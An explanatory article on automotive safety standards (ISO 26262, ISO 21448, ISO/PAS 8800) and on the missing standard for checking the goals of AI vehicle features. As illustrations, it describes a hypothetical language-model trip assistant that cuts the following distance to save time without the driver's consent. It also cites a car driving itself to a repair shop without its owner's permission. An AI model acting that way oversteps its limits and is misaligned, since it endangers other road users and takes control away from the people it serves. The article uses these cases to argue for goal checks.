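# ISO 26262, ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and goal checking for vehicle functions that use AI

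## Three questions about a vehicle function that uses AI

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from systems that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from systems that work as built but are not good enough for the conditions they meet on the road. Under both standards, engineers decide in advance what a vehicle function is for. Some newer functions use AI to infer what they should aim for during a trip. These functions can cause harm by pursuing the wrong aim. A goal check is any test of whether such an aim is authorised, correctly understood and acceptable. Researchers have proposed several goal checks,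 and a few official documents touch on the subject, but no published automotive standard covers it.

### A trip to the airport

Consider a car with two features. One is conditional motorway automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes without the driver's supervision and hands control back when it reaches its limits. The other is a trip assistant built on a large language model, an AI system that processes and produces text and can turn a spoken sentence into instructions for other software. The driver says, "I have to catch a five o'clock flight." On the driver's behalf, the assistant may change the route, the driving style (from relaxed to brisk, within a range the manufacturer has set) and bookings such as airport parking.

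The car is imaginary, but engineers have already built systems that connect language models to vehicle controls. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source example, Talk2Drive. One program transcribes the driver's speech, a language model interprets the text, and the software converts the model's answer into a command that moves the vehicle.

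Suppose the trip to the airport goes wrong because of a computing fault. The motorway automation commands 80 km/h through roadworks, but a single bit flips in memory and, contrary to the car's design, the speed controller receives 112. (In binary, 80 is 1010000 and 112 is 1110000.)

Or suppose that all the hardware and software are free of faults, but low winter sun washes out the camera image and the perception system does not recognise a truck standing in the lane. The car drives towards the truck even though every part is working as designed.

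Now suppose the electronics are sound and the perception system detects everything it should. The assistant calculates that the car will reach the terminal eleven minutes late, so it selects the briskest driving style, which shortens the headway (the gap to the vehicle in front, measured in seconds). At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so cutting the headway from two seconds to one reduces the gap from 60 metres to 30. The driver asked to catch a flight but said nothing about accepting a smaller safety margin, and the people in the car ahead had no say in the change.

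| What goes wrong | Question | Published automotive standard |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit turns 80 km/h into 112 | Does the function work as specified? | ISO 26262 |
| The perception system misses a stopped truck in low sun | Is the specified function good enough in the real world? | ISO 21448 |
| The assistant shortens headways to save time | Is the function pursuing an acceptable aim? | None |

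A good answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others. Memory that corrects its own errors would have prevented the wrong speed, but it does not help a camera facing the sun. With a better camera, the assistant would see the car ahead more clearly but still follow it too closely.

### The vocabulary

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that arises from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. The hazard is therefore a car travelling far too fast through roadworks, and the flipped bit is a cause of it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Both standards aim at the absence of *unreasonable* risk, not at zero risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

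The levels of driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering society, and run from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system shares control of steering and speed with the driver, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the level of the example car, the system watches the road instead of the driver, but a person must be ready to take over when the system reaches its limits. A Level 4 system handles those situations itself, and a Level 5 system does so with no restriction on where or when it can drive.

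Driving automation systems at Levels 1 to 4 are specified to work only under certain conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD of the example car might be motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. The car's automation level also matters for the headway problem, because a driver using a Level 3 system may be answering e-mail when the gap to the car ahead shrinks, and may not notice.

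A learned component is an element whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The example car has at least two, the perception system and the language model. No engineer wrote a rule for what a truck looks like in low sun, so there is no such rule to inspect when the perception system misses a truck.

The SAE levels describe how people and machines divide the work of driving, but not who decides what the trip is for. Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) proposed a separate concept for that in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*. They describe an autonomous vehicle as one that carries out tasks somebody has set for it. An agentic vehicle has agency, which they define as "the capacity to form, negotiate, and adapt goals", to interact with people and other machines, and to make decisions that involve values. In their example, a passenger has a heart attack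 on the way to a restaurant. The autonomous vehicle keeps to its route until somebody redirects it, while the agentic vehicle detects the emergency, heads for the nearest hospital, alerts the emergency services and cancels the restaurant booking.

Yu and colleagues also sketch five levels of agency, from 0 to 4. Basic cruise control is at level 0. A vehicle at level 2 can act on a request such as "take me to a quiet place", and one at level 3 can discuss alternatives and negotiate stops. The trip assistant is around level 2 or 3. The agency levels are independent of the SAE levels, so a driverless shuttle on a fixed route could rank high for automation and low for agency, and a car that a person drives throughout could have a highly agentic assistant.

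Yu and colleagues' proposal is conceptual and presents agentic vehicles as a category, not an imminent product. Some of their examples show why goals need checking. In one, a car refuses to give a ride and drives itself to a repair shop, "with or without the permission of its human owner". A worn brake might justify that trip and an overdue oil change would not, but in both cases someone has to decide whether the car may make that choice. Yu and colleagues recommend extending safety assurance from vehicle control to reasoning and intent, but they do not specify a method.

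Whole agentic vehicles of this kind are further off than single agentic features. An agentic feature, such as the trip assistant, interprets requests, forms plans and calls tools or vehicle functions to carry them out. The motorway automation contains learned components, but it is not an agentic feature, because it follows the route and driving style it receives.

Manufacturers commonly write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For the example car, one claim might be that the speed controller never acts on a corrupted command. The evidence could include tests in which engineers corrupt commands on purpose. The stated context is important because evidence gathered on dry motorways doesn't support claims about driving in snow.

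A "safety goal" in ISO 26262 is a requirement that engineers write, not an outcome that the vehicle is trying to achieve. Stolte, Bagschik and Maurer, who drew up safety goals for the actuation systems of automated vehicles, describe them as top-level safety requirements, which engineers then break down into more detailed ones. A safety goal for the example car could be "the vehicle shall not accelerate beyond the commanded speed". An agent goal is the outcome a system is pursuing at a given moment, such as "reach the terminal by a quarter past four", whether someone gave it that goal, it inferred the goal or it acquired the goal in training. The car can meet all its safety goals while its assistant pursues a bad agent goal, or break one even when the agent goal is harmless.

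### How the standards developed

ISO 26262 adapts an older and more general standard, IEC 61508, to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. It excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it has failed. This was a modest omission in 2011, since many of the systems covered did not have to interpret the road. It became more important as cars began to rely on cameras and radar, because a perception system can miss a truck even when nothing in it has failed.

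The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), came out in December 2018. It extended coverage to trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, and added guidance for semiconductors. A month later, ISO published a first document on the omitted subject, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), as ISO/PAS 21448. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can issue before a full International Standard is ready. It concentrated on emergency braking and similar interventions and on driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, and included a warning that higher levels might need additional measures.

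ISO 21448 replaced it in June 2022 as a full standard. ISO widened the scope to Levels 1 to 5 and added a clause on what manufacturers should do once customers are using the function. The standard also explicitly covers hazardous events caused by functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which deals with errors and inadequate outputs of AI elements in the vehicle, chiefly those built with machine learning.

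All of these documents are under revision. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on at least two parts of the draft third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*: the guideline part and the part on supporting processes. The ballot on supporting processes runs for twelve weeks, and that part's scope still excludes nominal performance. The next edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is at an earlier stage. The committee began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, and its scope is unchanged from the 2022 edition.

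ISO/PAS 8800 is growing into a series. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered a project for part 1, which will define the vocabulary for the series. UNECE's *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, a paper for the United Nations group on AI in vehicles, gives 2029 as the date for ISO 8800. In June 2026 ISO began work on two supporting reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and one that will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Other bodies are also writing guidance. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) covers the testing of AI components during development, but it is an information report without mandatory requirements.

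### No standard yet for the aim

As of December 2026, manufacturers can buy and follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but no published automotive standard covers checking an agent's goal. The closest is a draft from IEEE, the engineering association. Its project P3474 is meant to provide a framework for evaluating how well the behaviour of automated driving agents matches human intentions. The framework would specify data, methods, metrics and a minimum set of scenarios. IEEE approved the project on 22 May 2024, and it is still in progress. Its stated subject is driving agents, so it is uncertain how far the finished standard would apply to an assistant that rebooks parking and selects a driving style.

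Two published ISO documents cover related subjects. ISO 39003, *Guidance on ethical considerations relating to safety for autonomous vehicles* (2023), applies to vehicles in Level 5 mode, so it does not cover the example car. It also sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions, so an assessor could not use it to reject a design for making bad decisions.

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closer because it includes value alignment, the agreement of an AI system's behaviour with human values and with the intent people expect it to serve. Feakins and colleagues point out that the document gives the topic only a few short sections. The definition also does not specify what the system should do when intent and values conflict, as they may in the case of the five o'clock flight, where the driver intends to arrive on time but the safety of other people on the road is at stake.

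Much of the headway problem already belongs to ISO 21448, so an engineer could object that no new standard is necessary. ISO illustrates an insufficient specification with almost the same case, in which an adaptive cruise control follows too closely because its headway requirement is incomplete. The manufacturer should have set a safe minimum headway that no driving style can undercut, and the assistant's choice would then have done no harm. However, the assistant would still rank punctuality above the margin of safety, and it could act on that ranking in other ways. It could pick a faster road on which the motorway automation performs poorly, or remove a rest stop that a tired driver needs. Engineers can block each of these actions once they think of it, but to block them all before the car goes on sale, they would have to foresee every way the assistant could pursue an aim that it forms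 only after the driver has spoken.

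## Malfunction: what ISO 26262 covers

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning behaviour, where a system fails or does something its designers did not intend. Of the three problems on the trip to the airport, only the flipped bit caused a malfunction.

The standard distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) gives the definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a part can no longer perform its function as required. The flipped bit is a fault, the value 112 in place of 80 is an error, and the failure occurs when the controller no longer holds the commanded speed. After the error, a second computer that compared the two speeds could still prevent the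 failure.

### Random failures and systematic faults

A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable moment, but failures across many identical parts follow a probability distribution, so engineers can estimate how many to expect in a billion hours. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives the examples of a logic gate that produces a wrong value for one cycle and a gate that sticks at one value permanently.

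Systematic faults come from human mistakes, such as a wrong requirement or a coding bug. A bug is present in every car that runs the same software, and it takes effect whenever the same conditions recur. Backup copies offer little protection, and Schildbach notes that even independent teams writing the same program tend to make the same errors, and that nobody can test software as exhaustively as hardware. ISO 26262 therefore sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but controls systematic faults mainly through rules for the development process.

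### From the item to the ASIL

Development follows a V shape. Engineers work down the left side from a general description of the function to detailed requirements, build the hardware and software at the bottom, and test their way up the right side. Part 3 of the standard covers the first steps, which are item definition, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and the functional safety concept.

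An item is the system, or combination of systems, that carries out a function of the vehicle. The item definition for the example car's brakes would state that they slow the car by the amount the driver or the motorway automation requests. It would also describe the system's limits and its connections to the rest of the car, but would not specify which chips or programs to use.

In the HARA, engineers list the ways the function could go wrong. They often do this by applying prompts such as "too much", "too late" and "not requested" to each function. For the brakes, "not requested" identifies unintended full braking as a possible malfunction. The engineers then consider that malfunction in different driving situations, because full braking is far less dangerous in an empty car park than on a busy motorway. They rate each combination of malfunction and situation, called a hazardous event, on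 three scales.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
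| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Exposure is how often the vehicle is in the driving situation, not how often the fault occurs. At this stage there is no hardware design from which to estimate a failure rate. Schildbach describes controllability as the ability of an average driver, who is fit to drive and has ordinary training, to avoid the harm.

The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how strict the later work must be. Schildbach's simple rule for finding the ASIL is to add the three ratings. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest level. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, means QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough.

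### Unintended full braking on a motorway

Suppose the car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) when the brakes apply full force without a request, slowing it by 9 metres per second every second. Another car is following 30 metres, or one second, behind. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 49 km/h. With a two-second gap, the second car would stop about 15 metres behind the first.

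A collision like this can kill, so the engineers choose S3. Cars of this type spend much of their time on motorways, which gives E4. The engineers choose C3 because the driver of the braking car isn't pressing the brake pedal and so can't stop the braking by releasing it, and the driver behind has very little time to react. The three numbers add up to 10. Each row below the first changes only one of the three ratings.

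| Change | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |
| Injuries are severe but survival is probable | 2 | 4 | 3 | ASIL C |
| Injuries are light to moderate | 1 | 4 | 3 | ASIL B |
| The driving situation is less common | 3 | 3 | 3 | ASIL C |
| The driving situation is very rare | 3 | 1 | 3 | ASIL A |
| Most drivers could avoid the harm | 3 | 4 | 2 | ASIL C |
| Drivers could avoid the harm easily | 3 | 4 | 1 | ASIL B |
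| The event is controllable in general | 3 | 4 | 0 | QM |

Changing a rating by one class usually moves the result by one level, but a zero removes the ASIL altogether, so changing C1 to C0 can take an event straight from ASIL B to QM. An event rated QM can still be fatal. For example, one rated S3, E1 and C2 could kill someone, but its sum is only 6 because the situation is very rare and most drivers could cope. The classes also leave room for judgement, so two manufacturers can reach different ASILs for the same event.

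The engineers now write a safety goal, such as "the brakes shall not apply more force than requested", and assign it ASIL D.

### From the safety concept to finished parts

The functional safety concept sets out how the item will meet its safety goals. For the brakes, a monitor could compare the applied pressure with the requested pressure, release the brakes if the two differ, and warn the driver.

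The monitor must detect a fault and bring the system to a safe state in less than the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from the fault to the hazardous event (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). Suppose false braking becomes dangerous after 300 milliseconds. A monitor that detects the fault in 100 milliseconds and releases the brakes in another 100 is fast enough, and the car loses only 6 or 7 km/h.

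Engineers then refine the concept into technical requirements for particular hardware and software. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it serves, or the highest ASIL if it serves several goals.

The hardware target for ASIL D is at most 10 FIT ("failures in time", or failures per billion hours), which is one failure in 100 million hours. Schildbach gives this figure, along with 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies the same ASIL D limit, written as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, to a vehicle guidance system. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, this limit corresponds to about four failures a year that violate the safety goal.

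The parts share this budget, so if the supplier of a microcontroller specifies 3 FIT, 7 FIT remain for the other hardware. Schildbach argues that the permitted rates are generally too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but he also regards them as development targets and holds that finished systems fail far less often.

Two other metrics measure how well the hardware design handles faults. The single-point fault metric concerns faults that can violate a safety goal on their own because no safety mechanism covers them. The latent fault metric concerns hidden faults, such as a failed backup circuit that nobody notices until the main circuit also fails. Most analyses under ISO 26262 consider one or two failures at a time. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* builds diagrams of how failures combine and computes the probability of longer combinations.

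For software, the standard provides tables of methods, and its recommendations become stronger as the ASIL rises. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reproduce the table for error handling. The standard recommends error-correcting codes equally at every level. At ASIL C and D, it highly recommends graceful degradation, in which software prioritizes the functions most important for safety. It highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. Schildbach warns that this redundancy has limited benefit if independent teams make the same errors. The tables are better suited to hand-written code than to neural networks.

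Programs that share a computer need protection from one another. If the brake software runs alongside a program for the cabin lights, engineers must develop both to ASIL D unless they can show that the lighting program cannot interfere with the brake software. Memory protection can stop one program from overwriting the other's data, and a watchdog can check that tasks run in the right order and on time.

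An existing component can avoid the full process if it has a good enough record in the field. Schildbach gives the limit for ASIL D as 1 FIT, or one incident in a billion hours of use. This is ten times stricter than the hardware target, and few new components could have such a record.

On the right side of the V, engineers verify the parts, the assembled system and the vehicle against the requirements they wrote on the left side. For example, they could inject a false brake command and check whether the brake pressure falls within 200 milliseconds.

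ISO 26262 also requires confirmation measures, which check the safety work. In a confirmation review, reviewers judge whether a document provides convincing evidence of functional safety. Auditors examine the process the team followed, and assessors examine whether the item achieves the standard's objectives. The life cycle then continues through production, operation, service and decommissioning.

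### Why decomposition needs independence

Developing everything to a high ASIL is expensive, so ISO 26262 allows engineers to share a requirement between redundant parts, which is called ASIL decomposition. If either part can satisfy the requirement alone, and the parts are sufficiently independent, each can have a lower ASIL than the original requirement.

Suppose, for example, that the requirement to keep some light on the road at night has ASIL B. Engineers can develop each of the two headlamps to ASIL A, written A(B) to record the original level, because one lamp still lights the road if the other fails. This would not work if the lamps shared a fuse, because one blown fuse would put out both.

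Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose each of two brake monitors misses one false command in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss the same false command about once in a million. If 1 per cent of the misses have a cause that affects both monitors, the figure rises to about eleven in a million.

ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not detect the problem. Two computers that run identical brake software have a similar weakness because a bug will affect both, although the second computer does help when a chip breaks.

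Even when the parts are independent, decomposition does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures, so using two brake monitors with lower ASILs does not loosen the 10 FIT target. The confirmation measures also stay at the ASIL of the original safety goal.

### The assumption that the intended function is safe

All of this work compares a system with a description of what it should do. If that description is unsafe, a system can match it and still cause harm. ISO writes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that make the vehicle deviate from it.

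The premise suits a brake controller. Engineers can specify how much pressure should follow each request, measure the actual pressure, and treat any difference beyond a set tolerance as a malfunction. The controller does not need to distinguish a truck from a shadow. There is also little doubt that a brake should do what the driver requests. For similar reasons, ISO 21448 is not intended for existing functions such as stability control and airbags, which already have well-trusted methods of design and testing.

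The premise works less well once software decides when to brake. Suppose the motorway automation mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a stopped truck and requests full braking. The driver behind faces the same collision at 49 km/h, and the hazardous event should be rated the same S3, E4 and C3. The brakes cannot prevent this collision even though they meet every ASIL D requirement, because they deliver the requested force, so the monitor finds no disagreement and does not intervene.

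Mistaking the shadow for a truck could be seen as a systematic fault in the automation. ISO acknowledges this interpretation but treats such insufficiencies separately because they need different measures. For example, a 10 FIT budget would not help the automation distinguish a shadow from a truck.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a deviation. Schildbach points out that an automated vehicle has to deal with so many roads, weather conditions, animals and other drivers that the number of requirements grows very large and may even be infinite. If the requirements have gaps, engineers cannot always tell whether the vehicle has departed from them. The shortened headway goes undetected because the assistant selected a one-second gap from the permitted range and the speed controller held it.

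### When no driver is watching

ISO 26262 was also developed around systems that can safely switch off. If stability control detects a fault and shuts down, the driver still has steering and brakes. Motorway automation cannot safely shut down at 108 km/h while the driver is answering e-mail. It has to keep working until the driver takes over or the car reaches a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces risk when a trip cannot continue, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. The 2018 edition added guidance on fault tolerance, but the controllability rating still depends heavily on human reactions.

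A fault that briefly pulls the steering to one side on a busy motorway might be rated S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B, because an attentive driver can correct it easily. If the driver is not watching, controllability becomes C3 and the same fault in the same steering hardware is rated ASIL D. Schildbach expects controllability ratings to rise to C3 in general at Level 3 and above.

A stricter ASIL makes sense when nobody is ready to take control of the car. But when almost every event is rated C3, the rating no longer separates good designs from bad ones. A car that can drive itself to the shoulder after a computer failure gets the same rating as one that can only stop in its lane.

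*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes two new measures to fill this gap, mainly for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. Three of its six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

Transferability is a vehicle's ability to switch from its main automation to a fallback system safely and in time. The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition or another safe state within the fault tolerant time interval, without creating new hazards. The classes range from T0, where the vehicle switches seamlessly to a fully redundant system, to T3, where no fallback is defined or achievable. To justify a vehicle's class, engineers would deliberately introduce faults and record how quickly the vehicle reacted, where it stopped and how often it succeeded.

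Shinde and colleagues also compare the class that the manufacturer claims for a design with the class that tests support. Suppose the manufacturer claims a reliable stop on the shoulder (T1), but roadworks have closed the shoulder and the car can only stop in its lane (T2). The gap is one class, so the manufacturer must qualify its claim, extend the tests or restrict where the vehicle operates. If the gap is two classes or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the manufacturer changes the design or the permitted conditions.

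Predictability is the extent to which other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to their own response. Shinde and colleagues measure it in four ways:

- how closely the vehicle's motion matches what people would expect in that setting
- how clearly the motion reveals the next manoeuvre
- whether signals such as indicators and brake lights agree with the motion
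- how often the vehicle brakes or swerves without a visible or validated reason

The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 (best) to P3.

One formula for the clarity of a manoeuvre is 1 − *H*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of possible manoeuvres and *H* is the entropy, a measure of the observer's uncertainty. If an observer thinks a car is equally likely to stay in its lane or change lanes, the score is 0. If the observer is 90 per cent sure that it will change lanes, the score is about 0.53. The correct manoeuvre must also become clear early enough for the observer to react. The formula does not measure whether the manoeuvre is a good idea, so a car could score well when it is clearly about to follow another car too closely.

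To combine the measures, Shinde and colleagues start with the number of the transferability class. They add 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2, or 2 for P3, then cap the total at 3. A vehicle with T1 and P2 therefore gets a controllability score of C2.

The score becomes risky if engineers use it to set the ASIL. A vehicle with T0 and P0 would score C0, and under the normal rule C0 means QM. Unintended full braking would then need no ASIL, no matter how severe the crash, and neither would the fallback system behind the score. Shinde and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding engineers from counting the same fallback both as controllability and as a later safety measure. They also describe the score as supplementary evidence that should not relax the ASIL, but elsewhere in the proposal they associate low scores with lower ASILs. If the score cannot lower an ASIL, its main use is to document how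 well the fallback works.

The evidence for the proposal is so far theoretical, as Shinde and colleagues report no experiment. They present their rule for combining the classes as an illustration. The thresholds would need to be calibrated for each kind of vehicle, driving condition and observer. In testing, even 300 successful fallbacks in a row support a claim of only about 99 per cent reliability, at 95 per cent confidence. Shinde and colleagues also warn against training a vehicle to score well on these measures and then using the same scores as safety evidence, because the scores may improve without the vehicle becoming more predictable to people.

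In the Level 3 example car, the driver is still the official fallback. The proposal does not give the driver any more time, and someone answering e-mail cannot take over within 300 milliseconds.

### The third edition

According to the certification company UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), preparation for a third edition began in autumn 2023. The company expected publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics that needed updates.

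On 3 March 2026, ISO closed a round of comments on a working draft of the new edition's vocabulary part. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, lists Part 3 under a new name, "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase". The ballot on supporting processes runs until early January 2027, so the complete edition cannot appear this year and the 2018 edition remains current.

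The drafts keep the central assumption. ISO's working draft of part 7, which covers production, operation, service and decommissioning, excludes nominal performance from its scope, as does the part on supporting processes.

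## Functional insufficiency: what ISO 21448 covers

ISO 21448 covers the example car's failure to recognise the truck in low winter sun. ISO (2022) traces such failures to functional insufficiencies, which are of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, often an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that contributes to such behaviour. Neither has an effect until a triggering condition activates it.

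The cruise control with an incomplete headway requirement has an insufficient specification. So does a system that cannot process an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. ISO's examples of performance insufficiencies are limited sensor range, limited computing power and limited actuation.

Late recognition can come from either kind of insufficiency. At 108 km/h, the example car needs about 65 metres to stop, 15 metres during half a second of processing and 50 metres under full braking. Suppose it recognises the truck only 50 metres ahead. If the engineers asked for a range of 50 metres, the sensor meets the requirement but the specification is insufficient, and they would rewrite it. If they asked for 150 metres and the camera achieves only 50 in low sun, the performance is insufficient, and they would need a better sensor or a lower speed in low sun.

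### From a road sign to a rear-end collision

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. In one of ISO's examples, an AEB system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The table shows how that error leads to an injury, with some details added for illustration.

| Link | Meaning | Road-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition of the scenario that activates an insufficiency | A sign on a bend stands directly in front of the car |
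| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit on performance | The software cannot reliably distinguish such a sign from a vehicle |
| Output insufficiency | An inadequate output from one element of the system | The perception system reports a vehicle ahead |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole vehicle then does | The car brakes hard on an open road |
| Hazardous event | The hazard occurs in a scenario where it can lead to harm | Another car is following closely |
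| Harm | Physical injury or damage to health | The second driver cannot stop in time, and people are hurt |

The car behind contributes to the harm but is not its source. On an empty road, the same false braking would not injure anyone, but the insufficiency would still exist.

Some insufficiencies are hazardous only in combination. Suppose the AEB system brakes only when the camera and the radar both report an obstacle. A camera error alone then cannot trigger the brakes. But a large metal sign can also return a strong radar echo, so one sign could activate insufficiencies in both sensors.

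Hazardous behaviour can also be a failure to act. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can only partly observe the truck's load, so the car does not increase its distance and is too close if the ice falls.

Putze and colleagues also found that ISO 21448 defines a hazard, a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency by reference to "hazardous behaviour", but does not define hazardous behaviour itself. Defining it from the standard's diagrams requires those same three terms, which makes the definition circular. The researchers propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

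Engineers have to count hazardous behaviours in tests, so they need to know whether a brief touch of the brakes counts. In an example for one AEB system, the 2019 edition of ISO 21448 counts braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

Engineers do not assign an ASIL to these events. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), engineers can set a behaviour aside if every hazard it creates is either controllable in general or harmless. They cannot set aside false emergency braking, because it can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither controllable in general nor harmless.

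### Shrinking the hazardous areas

A scenario in ISO 21448 is a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events. Its description may include goals, such as staying between the lane markings. ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: preserve and enlarge | Area 2: fix the function or restrict its use |
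| Unknown | Area 4: no action needed | Area 3: search, and estimate the remaining risk |

Engineers search for hazardous scenarios in two ways. They can start with a known limit, such as a camera's poor performance in glare, and ask which roads and times of day would expose it. They can also start with road conditions and ask which parts of the system would perform poorly in them. Each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix then moves it to area 1.

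The 2019 edition gives the example of an AEB system that relies on radar. Manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can return echoes like those from an obstacle, so the engineers limit the strength or duration of the braking to reduce the damage from a false activation. They then test the known cases and eliminate all but one, a drinks can moving in front of the car. They accept that case because they assume it is very rare, and begin a long test drive to look for cases nobody has thought of.

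Fixes include better sensors and algorithms, limits on the function, and a handover to the driver. If the afternoon sun blinds a camera, for instance, the system can continue on radar and other sensors with less authority over the vehicle. The manufacturer of the example car could also exclude low sun from the ODD, but the car would then need to detect low sun reliably.

A scenario can be rare across the fleet and still be unacceptable. ISO gives the example of a particular structure that always makes the AEB system brake too hard. If a commuter drives past it twice a day on 250 days a year, the car will brake falsely 500 times a year, while the average for a million cars may hardly change.

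New features can also enlarge the hazardous areas again. ISO expects the average distance between unintended behaviours to rise as engineers correct problems, and to drop when they add or enable a function.

### Misuse and abuse

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use in a way the manufacturer did not intend. Misuse is direct if it can cause the hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car does not react to a stop sign. The driver's action is a triggering condition or part of one. Switching on a system outside its ODD counts as direct misuse even if the car has a location check meant to prevent it.

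Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse, but does not cause it. Examples are a driver falling asleep while using a Level 2 system and a passenger unbuckling a seat belt in a moving automated car. In the Level 3 example car, falling asleep would be misuse because the driver has to be ready to take over, but answering e-mail is not, because the feature allows it.

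Harm after indirect misuse often involves two insufficiencies. ISO describes a Level 2 car with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. An accident happens only if the car chooses a wrong path while the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect the inattention. Suppose the car chooses a wrong path once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and the camera misses 10 per cent of those lapses. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 200,000 hours. They may not be independent, because a driver who has come to trust the system on long, quiet roads may be least attentive there.

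Deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use are abuse, which is outside the scope of ISO 21448. The 2019 edition gives the example of a lane-keeping system that warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel. In the test drives, the only way to fool the hand detection was to alter the steering wheel on purpose. ISO classifies this as abuse, so it does not count against the system. Letting go of the wheel is foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer has to plan for.

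### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An acceptance criterion defines what level of risk is reasonable, for example no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. A validation target is a test result used as evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Manufacturers can justify a criterion in several ways. Under the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), a new system should not carry significantly more risk than comparable existing ones. The comparison covers total risk, so one hazard may increase if others decrease enough to compensate. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the manufacturer considers whether a further reduction in risk would be worth the sacrifice it requires. A positive risk balance means the system prevents more harm than it causes.

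Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct ISO's calculation for false emergency braking. The benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions. For example, if vehicles in one country travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, the average is one collision every 3 million kilometres. With a safety factor of 2, the criterion becomes at most one false emergency braking every 6 million kilometres.

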